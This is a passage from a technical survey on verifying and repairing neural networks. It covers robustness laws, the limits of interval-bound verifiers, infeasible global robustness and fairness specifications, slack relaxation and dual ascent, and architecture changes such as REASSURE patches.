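Here W and J are at least 1 and measure the range of the weights and their effect on the output, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. For the same network and Gaussian inputs with c = 1, the bound is at most 0.022, even if the network fits every label exactly. But two typical inputs are only about 1.4 apart on this scale, so fitting labels 1 and −1 at just two points requires a Lipschitz constant of about 1.4. With δ = 0.01, Peter's bound could exceed this only for networks with about 20 weights or fewer. Peter does not claim the constants are the best possible. At present, the law is more useful for predicting how network size has to grow than for ruling out a particular network.

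Even with better constants, the law would not be a certificate for a given data set, because it holds with high probability over random draws. An engineer's labels may happen to follow a smooth function that a small network can compute. When some layers are frozen, p in principle counts only the weights that repair may change, which makes the bound stronger. But the theorem requires the set of possible networks to be fixed before anyone draws the data, and the frozen weights usually come from training on the same data.

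Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with an experiment on MNIST in which accuracy under small adversarial changes jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 weights and reached 95% at around 3 million. Images vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels suggests, so d is replaced by an effective dimension. If that is between 15 and 150, nd is between about 1 million and 10 million, roughly in line with the weight counts in the experiment. Bubeck and Sellke describe the comparison as highly speculative.

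The limit on the weights is necessary in general. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network with an unusual activation in which a single enormous weight selects one of a huge number of smooth functions. For networks with one hidden layer of m ReLUs, however, Shmalo (2026) proved the law without any limit on the weights in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*. The bound is of order √(n/m), up to a logarithm, which matches √(nd/p) because such a network has about md weights. The proof merges ReLUs that have the same kink. Crossing one of the remaining kinks changes the slope by the merged unit's coefficient. The slope of a function with Lipschitz constant L can change by at most 2L, so a small L keeps these coefficients small even if the original weights were huge.

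Other work relaxes the assumptions about the data. Peter proves the same rate for a wider class of distributions if n is large enough compared with Q. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption and obtains a bound of order √(n/p), which is weaker by a factor of √d. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to classifiers.

### When each layer has a norm limit

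Engineers often guarantee a small Lipschitz constant by limiting each layer separately. A layer's norm here is the largest sum of absolute incoming weights at any of its units. The product of these norms over all layers, K, is again an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, with distance now measured as the largest change in any coordinate, so keeping K at or below 1 guarantees a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

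Requiring the product of the layer norms, K, to be at most 1 also excludes some functions whose Lipschitz constant is already 1. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster et al., 2018) gives the absolute value as an example. The obvious network for it, max(0, x) + max(0, −x), has two layers with norms of 1 and 2, so K = 2.

No ReLU network has a lower K. To prove this, Huster and colleagues define the "intrinsic variability" of a function's slope. For a function of one input, this is the sum of the sizes of the slope at the far left, every change in slope, and the slope at the far right. A straight line with slope s has a variability of 2|s|, and the absolute value has 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Applying a ReLU never increases the variability. The variability of a weighted sum is at most the largest variability among its terms times the sum of the absolute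 weights. Since the first layer starts with straight lines, the whole network has a variability of at most 2K. This must be at least 4 for the absolute value, so K ≥ 2.

The same calculation applies to the running example. As noted earlier, the output needs a slope of at least 1 to reach 0.5 by x = 0.4. By symmetry, it needs a slope of −1 or lower somewhere after x = 0.6. The variability is therefore at least 4, and K must be at least 2. The network

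y(x) = 0.6 − max(0, x − 0.5) − max(0, 0.5 − x)

meets every requirement with K = 2 and a Lipschitz constant of 1. If an engineer limits K to 1.9, the problem becomes infeasible for ReLU networks of every width and depth, even though a function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 satisfies the specification. The proof uses only the user's own constraints, so it is a certificate. With more inputs, the same calculation works along any straight line through the input space, provided that no coordinate changes faster than the distance along the line.

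### Properties that interval bounds cannot confirm

A network may satisfy a specification even if the verifier cannot confirm that it does. Verification with interval bounds is fast but imprecise. The verifier starts from the range of each input and computes a lower and an upper bound for every unit, layer by layer, as if the units in a layer could vary independently.

In the last network above, each ReLU lies between 0 and 0.1 when x is between 0.4 and 0.6. The interval lower bound on the output is therefore 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.4, which is too low to confirm the safety property. The true minimum is 0.5, because the two ReLUs are never positive at the same time. Splitting the region at x = 0.5 solves the problem, since one ReLU is then off in each half and both lower bounds are 0.5. Different weights also solve it. In

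y(x) = 0.5 − max(0, 0.4 − x) − max(0, x − 0.6),

both ReLUs are off throughout the safety region, so the interval bounds give exactly 0.5 without any splitting.

For some specifications, no choice of weights lets interval bounds confirm the property on every input box. Mirman and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that if a ReLU network gives the same output at several inputs, the box enclosing those inputs contains a smaller box on which interval bounds cannot exclude that output. Suppose a specification requires y(0) = y(1) = 0.1 and an output above 0.1 everywhere in between. Both networks above satisfy it, but every ReLU network that satisfies it has an interval strictly between 0 and 1 on which interval bounds fail to confirm that the output is above 0.1. For the second network, one such interval is 0.2 to 0.8, where the lower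 bound is 0.1 and the true minimum is 0.3.

This theorem applies to a given specification, but rules out only networks that pass this check on every interval without splitting. A repair loop whose verifier uses the check this way may therefore never accept a network, even though the specification is feasible. Some slack in the requirements can remove this obstacle, as the original running example shows.

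More precise verifiers track some of the dependence between units. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, found that such methods can exactly analyse networks for more functions of one input. With several inputs, exact analysis remains impossible for a class of functions that includes the maximum of two numbers, even with the most precise methods that approximate each ReLU separately. Splitting the input region into smaller boxes brings the bounds as close to the true range as needed, but the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs, as it did with the number of weights in the δ-decision procedure.

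## Properties that no useful network satisfies, and how to weaken them

Some specifications are infeasible for every architecture because no function can satisfy them and the accuracy constraints together. A common example is strict global robustness, which requires any two inputs within a distance ε of each other to get the same class. Local robustness requires this only around chosen inputs. On most input spaces, the only classifiers that satisfy strict global robustness give every input the same class.

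### A chain of small steps

Suppose the inputs lie between 0 and 1, and any two inputs within ε = 0.01 of each other must get the same class. Then 0 and 0.01 must get the same class, as must 0.01 and 0.02, and so on up to 1. A chain of at most 100 such steps links any two inputs, so every input must get the same class. This holds for networks of any width and depth, and even for discontinuous functions. It also holds on any connected input space, since small steps can lead from any point to any other.

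Constant classifiers satisfy the property, so the specification becomes infeasible only when the accuracy constraints require two different classes. The 101 inputs of the chain and the labels at its ends then form an infeasibility certificate. The repair loop may take a long time to find such a certificate. If the classifier is a single threshold, each counterexample is a pair of inputs at most 0.01 apart, one on each side of the threshold, and it rules out only the thresholds between them. The loop therefore needs at least 100 counterexamples, and it can run forever if an early-exit verifier returns closer and closer pairs.

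The argument fails if the input space consists of separate parts more than ε apart, because each part can then have its own class. Discrete inputs alone do not guarantee such gaps. Pixels in an ordinary image take 256 values, spaced 1/255 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. If changes of up to 8/255 in every pixel must leave the class unchanged, at most 32 such changes turn any image into any other, so all images must have the same class. Only an ε below 1/255 avoids this, and the property then never applies to two different images.

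Strict individual fairness has the same problem. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) defines it as requiring the same decision for any two people whose sensitive attributes differ and whose other attributes are within ε. Suppose the sensitive attribute is gender, the only other attribute is income, scaled from 0 to 1, and ε is 0.01. A man with income 0 must get the same decision as a woman with income 0.01, who must get the same decision as a man with income 0.02. Continuing in this way eventually links everyone, so the network must give everyone the same decision.

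If ε is zero, the chain cannot move along the income scale, and the decision only has to ignore gender. Categorical attributes such as occupation can also break the chain. Athavale and colleagues describe two earlier verifiers that compare people only if their categorical attributes match. Decisions can then differ between occupations, but within an occupation they still cannot depend on income.

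### Abstaining near the boundary

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) makes global robustness satisfiable by letting the network abstain. Two inputs within ε of each other must not get different classes, but the network may abstain on either. A chain of inputs, each within ε of the next, can then go from one class to another through a band where the network abstains.

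Whether the network abstains depends on an upper bound Kᵢ on the Lipschitz constant of each score i. If class j has the highest score, the network abstains unless this score exceeds every other score i by more than (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε, the most by which the lead can shrink within distance ε. Whenever the network gives a class, the original network gives that class to every input within ε. Using ε/2 in the rule is enough to prevent conflicting classes at two inputs within ε of each other.

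The earlier network, with output 0.6 − |x − 0.5|, becomes a classifier if we call an input "high" when the output is above 0.3 and "low" otherwise. The class changes at x = 0.2 and x = 0.8. The output has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so for ε = 0.01 the network has to abstain when its output is within 0.005 of 0.3, which happens on 2% of the inputs. Leino and colleagues use the product of the layers' norms as their bound on the Lipschitz constant. This product is 2 here, so the network would abstain on 4% of the inputs.

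A network that always abstains also satisfies the property. Leino and colleagues discourage this by treating abstention during training as a class that is never correct. The table gives their results, where ε is a Euclidean distance.

| Data set | ε | Accuracy of an ordinary network | Accuracy of their network if it never abstains | Correct without abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 95.7% |
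| MNIST | 1.58 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 85.7% | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | 35.9% | 35.5% | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the specially trained network abstained on 18.6% of the test images even though it gave the right class the highest score. Adding the abstention rule to an ordinary network would satisfy the property immediately but make the network useless. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a Lipschitz bound above 10 million, compared with 15.8 for the specially trained one, and the rule certified none of its answers.

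### Requiring robustness only of confident outputs

A classifier usually converts its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, and its confidence is the highest of these probabilities. Athavale and colleagues require robustness only where confidence is high. If confidence exceeds a threshold κ at some input, every input within ε of it must get the same class. Inputs near a decision boundary are exempt as long as the network's confidence on them doesn't exceed κ.

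With two classes, confidence exceeds κ exactly when the scores differ by more than ln(κ/(1 − κ)). If the score difference has Lipschitz constant K, the property therefore holds whenever Kε ≤ ln(κ/(1 − κ)). For ε = 0.001, a threshold of κ = 0.6 allows K up to 405, and κ = 0.99 allows K up to about 4,600, which permits many useful classifiers.

Athavale and colleagues verified four networks with up to 50 neurons. The one for German credit decisions was robust above a confidence of 0.75 and had counterexamples below 0.7. It was also fair with respect to gender and age above a confidence of 0.5. A network trained on the COMPAS data, which concern defendants' risk of reoffending, had counterexamples for gender at every threshold. For ethnicity, it was provably fair only above 0.999. One counterexample had a confidence of 0.969, and the range between these two values was left undecided.

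A repair tool can satisfy this weakened property trivially by lowering the network's confidence. Dividing all the weights and constants of the output layer by 1,000 leaves every predicted class unchanged but brings the probabilities so close together that the confidence never reaches the threshold. Accuracy constraints on the classes do not prevent this. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that networks with low confidence pass trivially, and argue that an accurate network with low confidence is undesirable anyway. For repair, the specification must also require the network to be confident and correct on a minimum share of ordinary inputs.

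*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) weakens the property further. Its symmetric version forbids different classes only if the network is confident at both inputs. Suppose the difference between two scores is x and the confidence threshold is 0.75. The network is then confident when x is above 1.099 or below −1.099. With ε = 1.5, the pair 1.1 and −0.4 violates the original version but not the symmetric one. If the system treats low-confidence outputs as abstentions, the symmetric version is the same as Leino and colleagues' definition.

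The table shows the lowest confidence threshold at which the TwoSafe tool proved each version within two hours. The LHC network classifies particles at CERN, and the HAR network recognises human activities from 561 sensor inputs.

| Network | ReLUs | ε | Original version | Symmetric version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LHC | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| ACAS Xu, on a box of inputs | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
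| HAR | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| HAR | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

TwoSafe ran out of time or memory at most of the lower thresholds, so the question remains open there. The exception was HAR with ε = 0.01 and a threshold of 0.6, where TwoSafe found a counterexample to the symmetric version. According to Athavale and colleagues, the 2024 experiments had used networks with at most 15 ReLUs for comparable proofs.

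### When the data contradict the property

A property can also conflict with a training label. If the property requires class A at an input where a data point requires class B, those two requirements are a certificate of infeasibility. For local robustness, two examples with different labels conflict if they are at most 2ε apart, because their ε-balls then overlap or touch, as in the previous section.

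An engineer can look for conflicting pairs before starting the repair. If there are k such pairs and no two share an example, at least k examples have to lose their label or their robustness guarantee. For instance, if 1,000 images contain 30 such pairs, no network can be robustly correct on more than 97% of the images.

Labels can also be uncertain. If some inputs belong to class A 90% of the time and to class B otherwise, even the best classifier is wrong on 10% of them. The Bayes error is this unavoidable error averaged over all inputs. Certified robust accuracy, the share of examples for which the network provably predicts the right class throughout the surrounding ball, cannot exceed 100% minus the Bayes error. Examples near a boundary usually reduce it further.

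Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, estimate this further loss. They spread each example's label evenly over its ball, which blurs the classes into each other, and calculate the share of this blurred data that is too close to a boundary or has a minority label. On Moons, an artificial data set with two crescent-shaped classes, the Bayes error is 8.54%. Their limit on certified robust accuracy is 85.72%, and a trained network reached 84.24%. For CIFAR-10, their limit is 67.49%, and the best published result rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023.

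However, the formula is not always a valid upper limit. Suppose two classes are equally common, with every example of one at x = 0 and every example of the other at x = 2.5, and ε is 1. A threshold at 1.25 gives the right class throughout both ε-balls, so certified robust accuracy is 100%. But the formula gives a limit of 75%, because it is calculated from the blurred data, which extend closer to the boundary than the real examples. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and Sun also had to estimate the distribution by replacing each image with a smooth bump, which can itself create overlap. Their 67.49% may still be a reasonable forecast, but it does not prove that a higher target is infeasible.

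*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) considers a weaker requirement that lets the network fail on a small share of perturbations. It finds that uncertain labels still limit accuracy, but the limit depends on the error for a much smaller ball of perturbations.

### Why common image data do not force a conflict

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured how far apart the classes are in four image data sets, where the distance between two images is the largest difference in any pixel value.

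| Data set | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Usual ε | Distance needed (more than 2ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 | 0.062 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 | 0.062 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

For SVHN, a collection of house numbers, they first removed three of 73,257 training images, including a duplicate with conflicting labels. Restricted ImageNet had three pairs of duplicates with conflicting labels and two very noisy images.

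They also proved that a robust and accurate function always exists when the classes are separated. If every two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart, the function can give each input the class of its nearest example. An input less than r from an example is closer to it than to any example of another class, so it gets the correct class. On CIFAR-10 this works up to a radius of 0.106, more than three times the usual ε. The function still changes class somewhere between examples of different classes, so it does not satisfy strict global robustness.

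This settles whether the labels and local robustness conflict for a listed set of images, and at the usual radii they do not. A particular network may still be too small to satisfy both, for the reasons in the previous section. The evidence is weaker for images not yet collected, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, because classes can be separated in a sample but not in the full distribution. Zhang and Sun object that photographs lose information, and note that human annotators disagreed on the labels of more than a third of CIFAR-10 images.

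Yang and colleagues argue that the obstacle lies in training. The most robust methods they tested had large gaps between training and test accuracy, and adding dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, narrowed the gap for two of them. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and emphasises the amount of training data.

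### Putting a price on violations

If a specification really is infeasible, slack variables can show how much it must be weakened. A slack variable sᵢ ≥ 0 loosens the requirement gᵢ ≥ 0 to gᵢ ≥ −sᵢ, and the removal step adds a penalty on slack to its objective. As *Constrained Convolutional Neural Networks for Weakly Supervised Segmentation* (2015) notes, any set of linear constraints then has a solution.

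The price determines which requirement gives way. In the straight-line version of the running example, let s₁ and s₂ raise the accuracy limits of 0.1 at the two ends, and let s₃ lower the safety threshold of 0.5. The Farkas multipliers from the earlier proof show that every solution satisfies

½s₁ + ½s₂ + s₃ ≥ 0.4.

The best line is constant under each of the following rules, but its height varies.

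| What the rule minimises | Height of the line | Increase in each accuracy limit | Reduction of the safety threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total slack | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Sum of squared slacks | 0.233 | 0.133 | 0.267 |
| Largest slack | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total slack, with safety slack costing three times as much | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |

Minimising the total relaxation gives up the safety requirement, because lowering one threshold adds less to the total than raising two limits. If each counterexample has its own slack variable, the result also depends on how many counterexamples the loop has collected. With one counterexample, minimising the total gives up safety, but with three (at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6) it gives up accuracy. Using one slack variable per property avoids this dependence.

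Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, adjust the requirements during training. Their method loosens each requirement until the gain in performance from loosening it slightly more equals the additional cost. With a quadratic cost, the problem is to

minimise J(θ) + (β/2) · Σuᵢ² subject to gᵢ(θ) ≥ −uᵢ for every i.

The Lagrange multiplier λᵢ is the rate at which J would fall if requirement i were loosened slightly. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) derives the best relaxation as uᵢ = λᵢ/β, so the requirements that reduce performance the most are loosened the most. A larger β enforces the requirements more strictly. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) applies the idea to individual training examples for language models and recovers the original problem as β goes to infinity.

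A quadratic penalty on slack also weakens requirements that the network can meet. Suppose J is θ²/2 and the requirement is θ ≥ 1, which θ = 1 satisfies. With β = 9, the result is θ = 0.9, because the penalty for a small violation is close to zero. A linear penalty of β per unit of slack leaves the requirement intact if β is at least 1, the multiplier of the original problem. A linear penalty above the multiplier is therefore preferable for a safety property, although the engineer rarely knows the multiplier in advance.

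Other methods choose the slack differently. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) trains a second network to supply the slack across a continuous set of inputs. *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, 2023) searches for a policy and its constraint levels together.

### Growing multipliers

Constrained training often uses dual ascent, which alternates between two steps. The first minimises the objective J plus the sum of each constraint's violation times its multiplier. The second raises the multiplier of each violated constraint in proportion to its violation. If no weights satisfy all the constraints, some violation always remains, so engineers often take steadily growing multipliers as a sign of infeasibility.

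For linear constraints, this can lead to a proof of infeasibility. In the straight-line example, with the sum of squared weights as J and small enough steps, the three multipliers eventually grow in the ratio 1:1:2. The Farkas multipliers ½, ½ and 1 have the same ratio, so the engineer can use this ratio as a candidate certificate and check it exactly.

Growing multipliers do not prove that a specification is infeasible, even in convex problems. For example, if we minimise θ subject to θ² ≤ 0, the only solution is θ = 0. For any multiplier λ > 0, minimising θ + λθ² gives θ = −1/(2λ), which still violates the constraint, so λ grows forever. Proving infeasibility requires comparing values of the objective J. For any fixed nonnegative multipliers, the minimum of the sum of J and the weighted constraint terms (which are negative where a constraint holds with room to spare) is a lower bound on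 J for every solution. If this bound exceeds the largest value J can take, there is no solution.

The comparison is also valid for neural networks, but it requires the true minimum over all permitted weights, which gradient descent does not guarantee. Without that minimum, the multiplier can keep growing even when some network satisfies the requirement. For example, let a single ReLU output max(0, θx), require the output to be at least 1 at x = 1, and let J be the squared distance from the original weight, θ = −1. The ReLU is off at that weight, so the gradient is zero and θ never moves. The multiplier then grows by the same amount in every round, although θ = 1 satisfies the requirement. Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, note that dual ascent can converge in objective value in nonconvex problems without guaranteeing a feasible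 result.

*Feasible Learning* (2025) reports an infeasible problem in which the task was to predict people's ages from photographs with zero error on every training example. The data contained duplicate photographs with different ages, which proves infeasibility without any need to look at the multipliers. Some multipliers grew indefinitely and destabilised training, and performance fell below that of ordinary training. A resilient version, which allows slack in the requirements but penalises it, did better than ordinary training for suitable penalties. If the penalty on slack is linear with coefficient β, no multiplier at the optimum exceeds β, so the growth stops there. A multiplier that reaches β suggests that the network is violating the corresponding requirement.

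### Who may weaken a safety requirement

Automatic relaxation is easiest to justify when the original numbers were guesses. Hounie and colleagues argue that engineers often know little about the data and can find out how much a requirement worsens performance only by solving the training problem. In *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024), the requirements are limits on the prediction error at each future time step. An engineer who sets a limit too low loses little if the algorithm raises it.

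By contrast, people usually set a safety threshold because they have judged that violating it could cause harm that the training loss does not measure. If the algorithm is allowed to loosen the threshold to reduce the loss, whoever sets β decides, perhaps without realising it, how much safety to give up for accuracy. The verifier then confirms the weakened property, and a report that records only "verified" does not show that the property changed.

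Changing the form of a property raises the same issue. Athavale and colleagues justify their symmetric version by assuming that a person inspects low-confidence outputs or the system defers its decision. This may work for loan applications with enough staff, but an unmanned aircraft on a collision course needs advice at once. Before a collision-avoidance network is allowed to abstain, someone has to specify what the aircraft does instead and show that this is safe.

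It is reasonable for the algorithm to calculate possible relaxations and for the person responsible for the hazard to choose among them. The algorithm can keep the safety properties fixed, find the smallest loss of accuracy that makes the problem feasible, and use the deletion filter described earlier to identify and report the conflicting requirements. It may also adjust accuracy limits on its own within an agreed range.

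Automatic relaxation can also hide a better remedy. In the running example, minimising total slack for a straight line lowers the safety threshold, and the repair then succeeds. The result does not show that a network with two hidden ReLUs could have met the original requirement.

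## Changing the architecture

With two hidden ReLUs, the running example has a solution that leaves the safety requirement at its original strength:

y(x) = 1.25 · max(0, x) − 2.5 · max(0, x − 0.5).

| x | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y(x) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0 |

The first unit makes the output rise, and the second switches on at x = 0.5 and makes it fall. Adding one unit removes the infeasibility here, but some specifications cannot be satisfied by a network of any size, so it makes sense to check for this before enlarging the network.

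### When a large enough network exists

By the universal approximation theorem, a ReLU network with one wide enough hidden layer can approximate any continuous function to within any given tolerance at every point of a closed and bounded input set. If a continuous function meets every requirement with a margin of m, any network within m of it also meets them all. In the running example, if a continuous function is zero at both ends and at least 0.6 between 0.4 and 0.6, every network within 0.1 of it is a solution.

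Such a function exists whenever the following conditions hold:

- There are finitely many requirements, each with a closed and bounded input set. (A data point counts as an input set with one member.)
- Each requirement permits a convex set of outputs.
- At every input, some output meets all the requirements that apply there, with a margin of at least m.

To see why, choose a suitable output for each input. Because the input sets are closed, requirements that do not apply at an input do not apply at nearby inputs either, so the chosen output is suitable throughout a small neighbourhood. Finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover the input set, and averaging their outputs with continuously varying weights gives a continuous function. Because the permitted sets are convex, an average of suitable outputs is also suitable.

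The ACAS Xu property φ2 allows a non-convex set of outputs. The set becomes convex if the engineer fixes in advance which of the other four scores must be at least as high as the score for "clear of conflict".

If a property allows no margin of error, a continuous function can satisfy it even when no network does. For example, no ReLU network satisfies y(x) = x² exactly for every x from 0 to 1, because the graph of a ReLU network consists of finitely many straight pieces. If the property allows an error of up to τ > 0, some ReLU network satisfies it. That network needs at least 1/√(8τ) pieces, because every straight line misses x² by at least h²/8 somewhere on an interval of length h. For τ = 0.0001, it needs at least 36 pieces, which requires at least 35 ReLUs if the network has one hidden layer.

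The theorem gives no useful size for a particular specification. *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) quotes a sharper result for deep networks. By that result, a width of six would be enough for a sufficiently deep network with five inputs and five outputs, as in ACAS Xu. But the error in that result is averaged over all inputs, so a network can have a tiny error and still violate a safety property on a small region.

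### Solutions that a fast verifier can confirm

The repair loop also needs a network that its verifier can accept. The two-unit solution above satisfies the safety property, but the verifier can never confirm this with interval bounds, however finely it splits the region. On a piece of width h that ends at x = 0.6, the lower bound is 0.5 − 1.25h, which is always too low. Multiplying both output weights by 1.2 raises the output to at least 0.6 throughout the safety region, and the verifier can then confirm the property using three pieces: 0.4 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.55 and 0.55 to 0.6.

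In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved that a suitable network always exists if there is some tolerance. For every continuous function on a closed and bounded input set and every δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds on every box are within δ of the function's true range there. Their construction cuts the function horizontally into slices of height δ/2, builds each slice from small bumps on a grid, and clips it so that its interval bounds cannot exceed the slice's height. Only a few slices near the top and bottom of the true range can then make the bounds imprecise.

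The construction is far too large to use. The grid must be fine enough that the function changes by at most δ/2 between neighbouring points. For a function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and δ = 0.1, each input ranging from 0 to 1 needs 20 steps. With five inputs the grid has 3.2 million cells, and with the 784 pixels of a handwritten-digit image it has about 10^1020.

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extended the theorem to sigmoids and many other activations. Wang and colleagues also proved that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient construction exists. Computing interval bounds is fast, so an efficient construction would give a fast way to estimate the range of any network's output. Estimating that range is hard because networks can encode logical formulas. The difficulty remains even if the engineer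 already has a network that satisfies the property and only wants an equivalent one that interval bounds can verify.

Baader and colleagues conclude that if training fails to find a certifiable network, either the network was too small or the optimiser was unsuccessful. Their theorem does not determine which.

### Growing a network without changing its function

An engineer can enlarge a network without changing its output on any input, using two operations known as Net2Net. The first widens a layer by copying one of its hidden units, with the same incoming weights, and dividing each of the original outgoing weights between the two units. The second deepens a ReLU network by inserting a layer that passes on the previous layer's values unchanged. Those values are already non-negative, so another ReLU has no effect on them.

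The repair loop can then resume where it stopped and keep its counterexamples, but any proof of infeasibility has to start again, as with the larger Lyapunov templates.

If the two copies of a unit have equal outgoing weights, gradient descent changes them in the same way, so they keep acting as a single unit. Splitting the outgoing weight unequally avoids this. Another option is to add a unit with different incoming weights and an outgoing weight of zero. Suppose the running example starts with the one-unit network 1.25 · max(0, x), which is safe but outputs 1.25 at x = 1, where the output must be at most 0.1. Adding the unit max(0, x − 0.5) with an outgoing weight of zero does not change the network's output at first. The removal step can then meet every requirement by setting that weight to any value from −2.5 to −2.3.

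If a frozen layer maps different inputs to the same values, at least some of the new units have to receive the original input to separate those inputs.

Growing the network also makes the removal step less informative. With enough hidden units, a network can fit any finite list of demands that don't contradict each other at the same input, even if the whole specification is infeasible, as with the two touching regions. Only the verifier can show that the larger network satisfies the whole specification.

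### Patches for faulty regions

Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, add units only where the network is wrong. Their tool, REASSURE, starts from a faulty input and finds the linear region around it, which is the set of inputs with the same pattern of active ReLUs. This region is a polytope, and the network is linear on it. REASSURE then builds a patch from two parts:

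1. A linear program finds a linear function p(x) that brings the output into the permitted set throughout the region when added to it. Among all such functions, it chooses one whose largest absolute value on the region is as small as possible.
2. A support network g(x) equals 1 on the region and falls to 0 a short distance outside it.

The patch, which REASSURE adds to the original output, is

max(0, p(x) + K·g(x) − K) − max(0, −p(x) + K·g(x) − K),

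where K is at least as large as |p(x)| at any input. Inside the region, g is 1 and the patch equals p. Where g is 0, both terms are zero and the original output remains.

The paper's example has two inputs between 0 and 1 and requires an output between 0 and 2. In the faulty region, the network outputs 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, which reaches 3 at the corner (1, 1). The paper's patch function, −(x₁ + x₂)/2, lowers this to 2. But at another corner of the region, (0.2, 0.4), it lowers the output from 0 to −0.3, below the lower limit. Adding 0.5 − 0.5x₁ − x₂ instead meets both limits, and this patch is no larger. Running the verifier on the repaired network is worthwhile even when the repair method guarantees a correct result.

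A patch can also solve the running example. If the original network always outputs zero, p is 0.5, and g equals 1 from 0.4 to 0.6 and falls to zero at 0.3 and 0.7, the patched network meets every requirement and needs seven ReLUs. However, REASSURE normally patches a whole linear region. For this network, that region is the interval from 0 to 1, so p would have to meet the accuracy constraints as well, and the Farkas proof for straight lines rules this out.

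Fu and Li prove that REASSURE can always find a repair, but their proof assumes one convex set of permitted outputs for the whole specification. Under that assumption, the patch can simply make the output constant on the region, at any permitted value. The proof does not cover requirements with different permitted outputs in the same region, which is why REASSURE did not detect the conflict in the earlier three-point example. Tao and colleagues point out that neighbouring regions with different requirements can cause a similar error, because the output on their common boundary may violate both requirements.

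Patches preserve accuracy very well when the requirements are compatible. Fu and Li repaired a simplified collision-avoidance network with three inputs. The property requires "strong right" to have the highest score when an intruder approaches from the left. REASSURE patched all 87 faulty regions in 2.5 seconds, and accuracy fell from 97.9% to 97.8%. With decoupled repair, accuracy fell to 85.6%.

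The patches do not generalise, however. When Fu and Li repaired 100 misclassified MNIST test images, accuracy on the 10,000-image test set rose from 98% to 99%, the gain expected from correcting only those 100 images. Tao and colleagues repaired 100 foggy digits and found no improvement on 9,000 others. A lookup table that stored the 100 images with their correct labels gave the same result in less than a second, whereas REASSURE took between 8 minutes and more than 4 hours, depending on the network.

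Each faulty region also needs its own patch. On the collision-avoidance network, a patch had 66 parameters on average, so 87 patches add about 5,700 parameters to the original 3,000 or so. The growth is much larger for networks with many inputs. Tao and colleagues patched 500 regions of a digit classifier with eight hidden layers of 100 units, which increased the number of parameters from 150,210 to about 318 million. Classifying a single image then took one minute and 8 GB of memory. To limit this growth, Fu and Li suggest removing redundant inequalities from the description of each region or building the patch from a later layer with fewer units. On the collision-avoidance network, removing redundant inequalities left about 3 of 125 per region.

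When a property covers a large input set, the number of faulty regions is often the main obstacle. This number can grow exponentially with the network's depth, and REASSURE has no method for listing the regions.

### Searching for a better block

*ArchRepair* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) replaces part of the architecture instead of adding to it. The tool first looks for neurons that are active more often on misclassified images than on correctly classified ones, taking into account how strongly each neuron affects the loss. It then selects the block, a group of neighbouring layers, with the most suspicious neurons. Every possible connection within this block starts as a weighted mixture of six operations, such as a convolution, a pooling step or no connection. Training alternates between adjusting the mixture and adjusting the network's weights. The tool then keeps the strongest operation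 for each connection and retrains the block.

On CIFAR-10, this raised the accuracy of an 18-layer network from 85.0% to 88.5%, compared with 86.8% for the best of six other repair methods. It took about 19 hours, while methods that adjust selected neurons took up to three and a half hours. On a different network and a harder data set, accuracy fell from 48.7% to 46.4%, and none of the other methods improved it either.

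It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the new architecture. Qi and colleagues compare searches over a single layer with searches over a block, but their ablation doesn't include retraining the same block with its original design. In a preliminary test, retraining only the weights of one block gave 85.2%, but that block was chosen differently.

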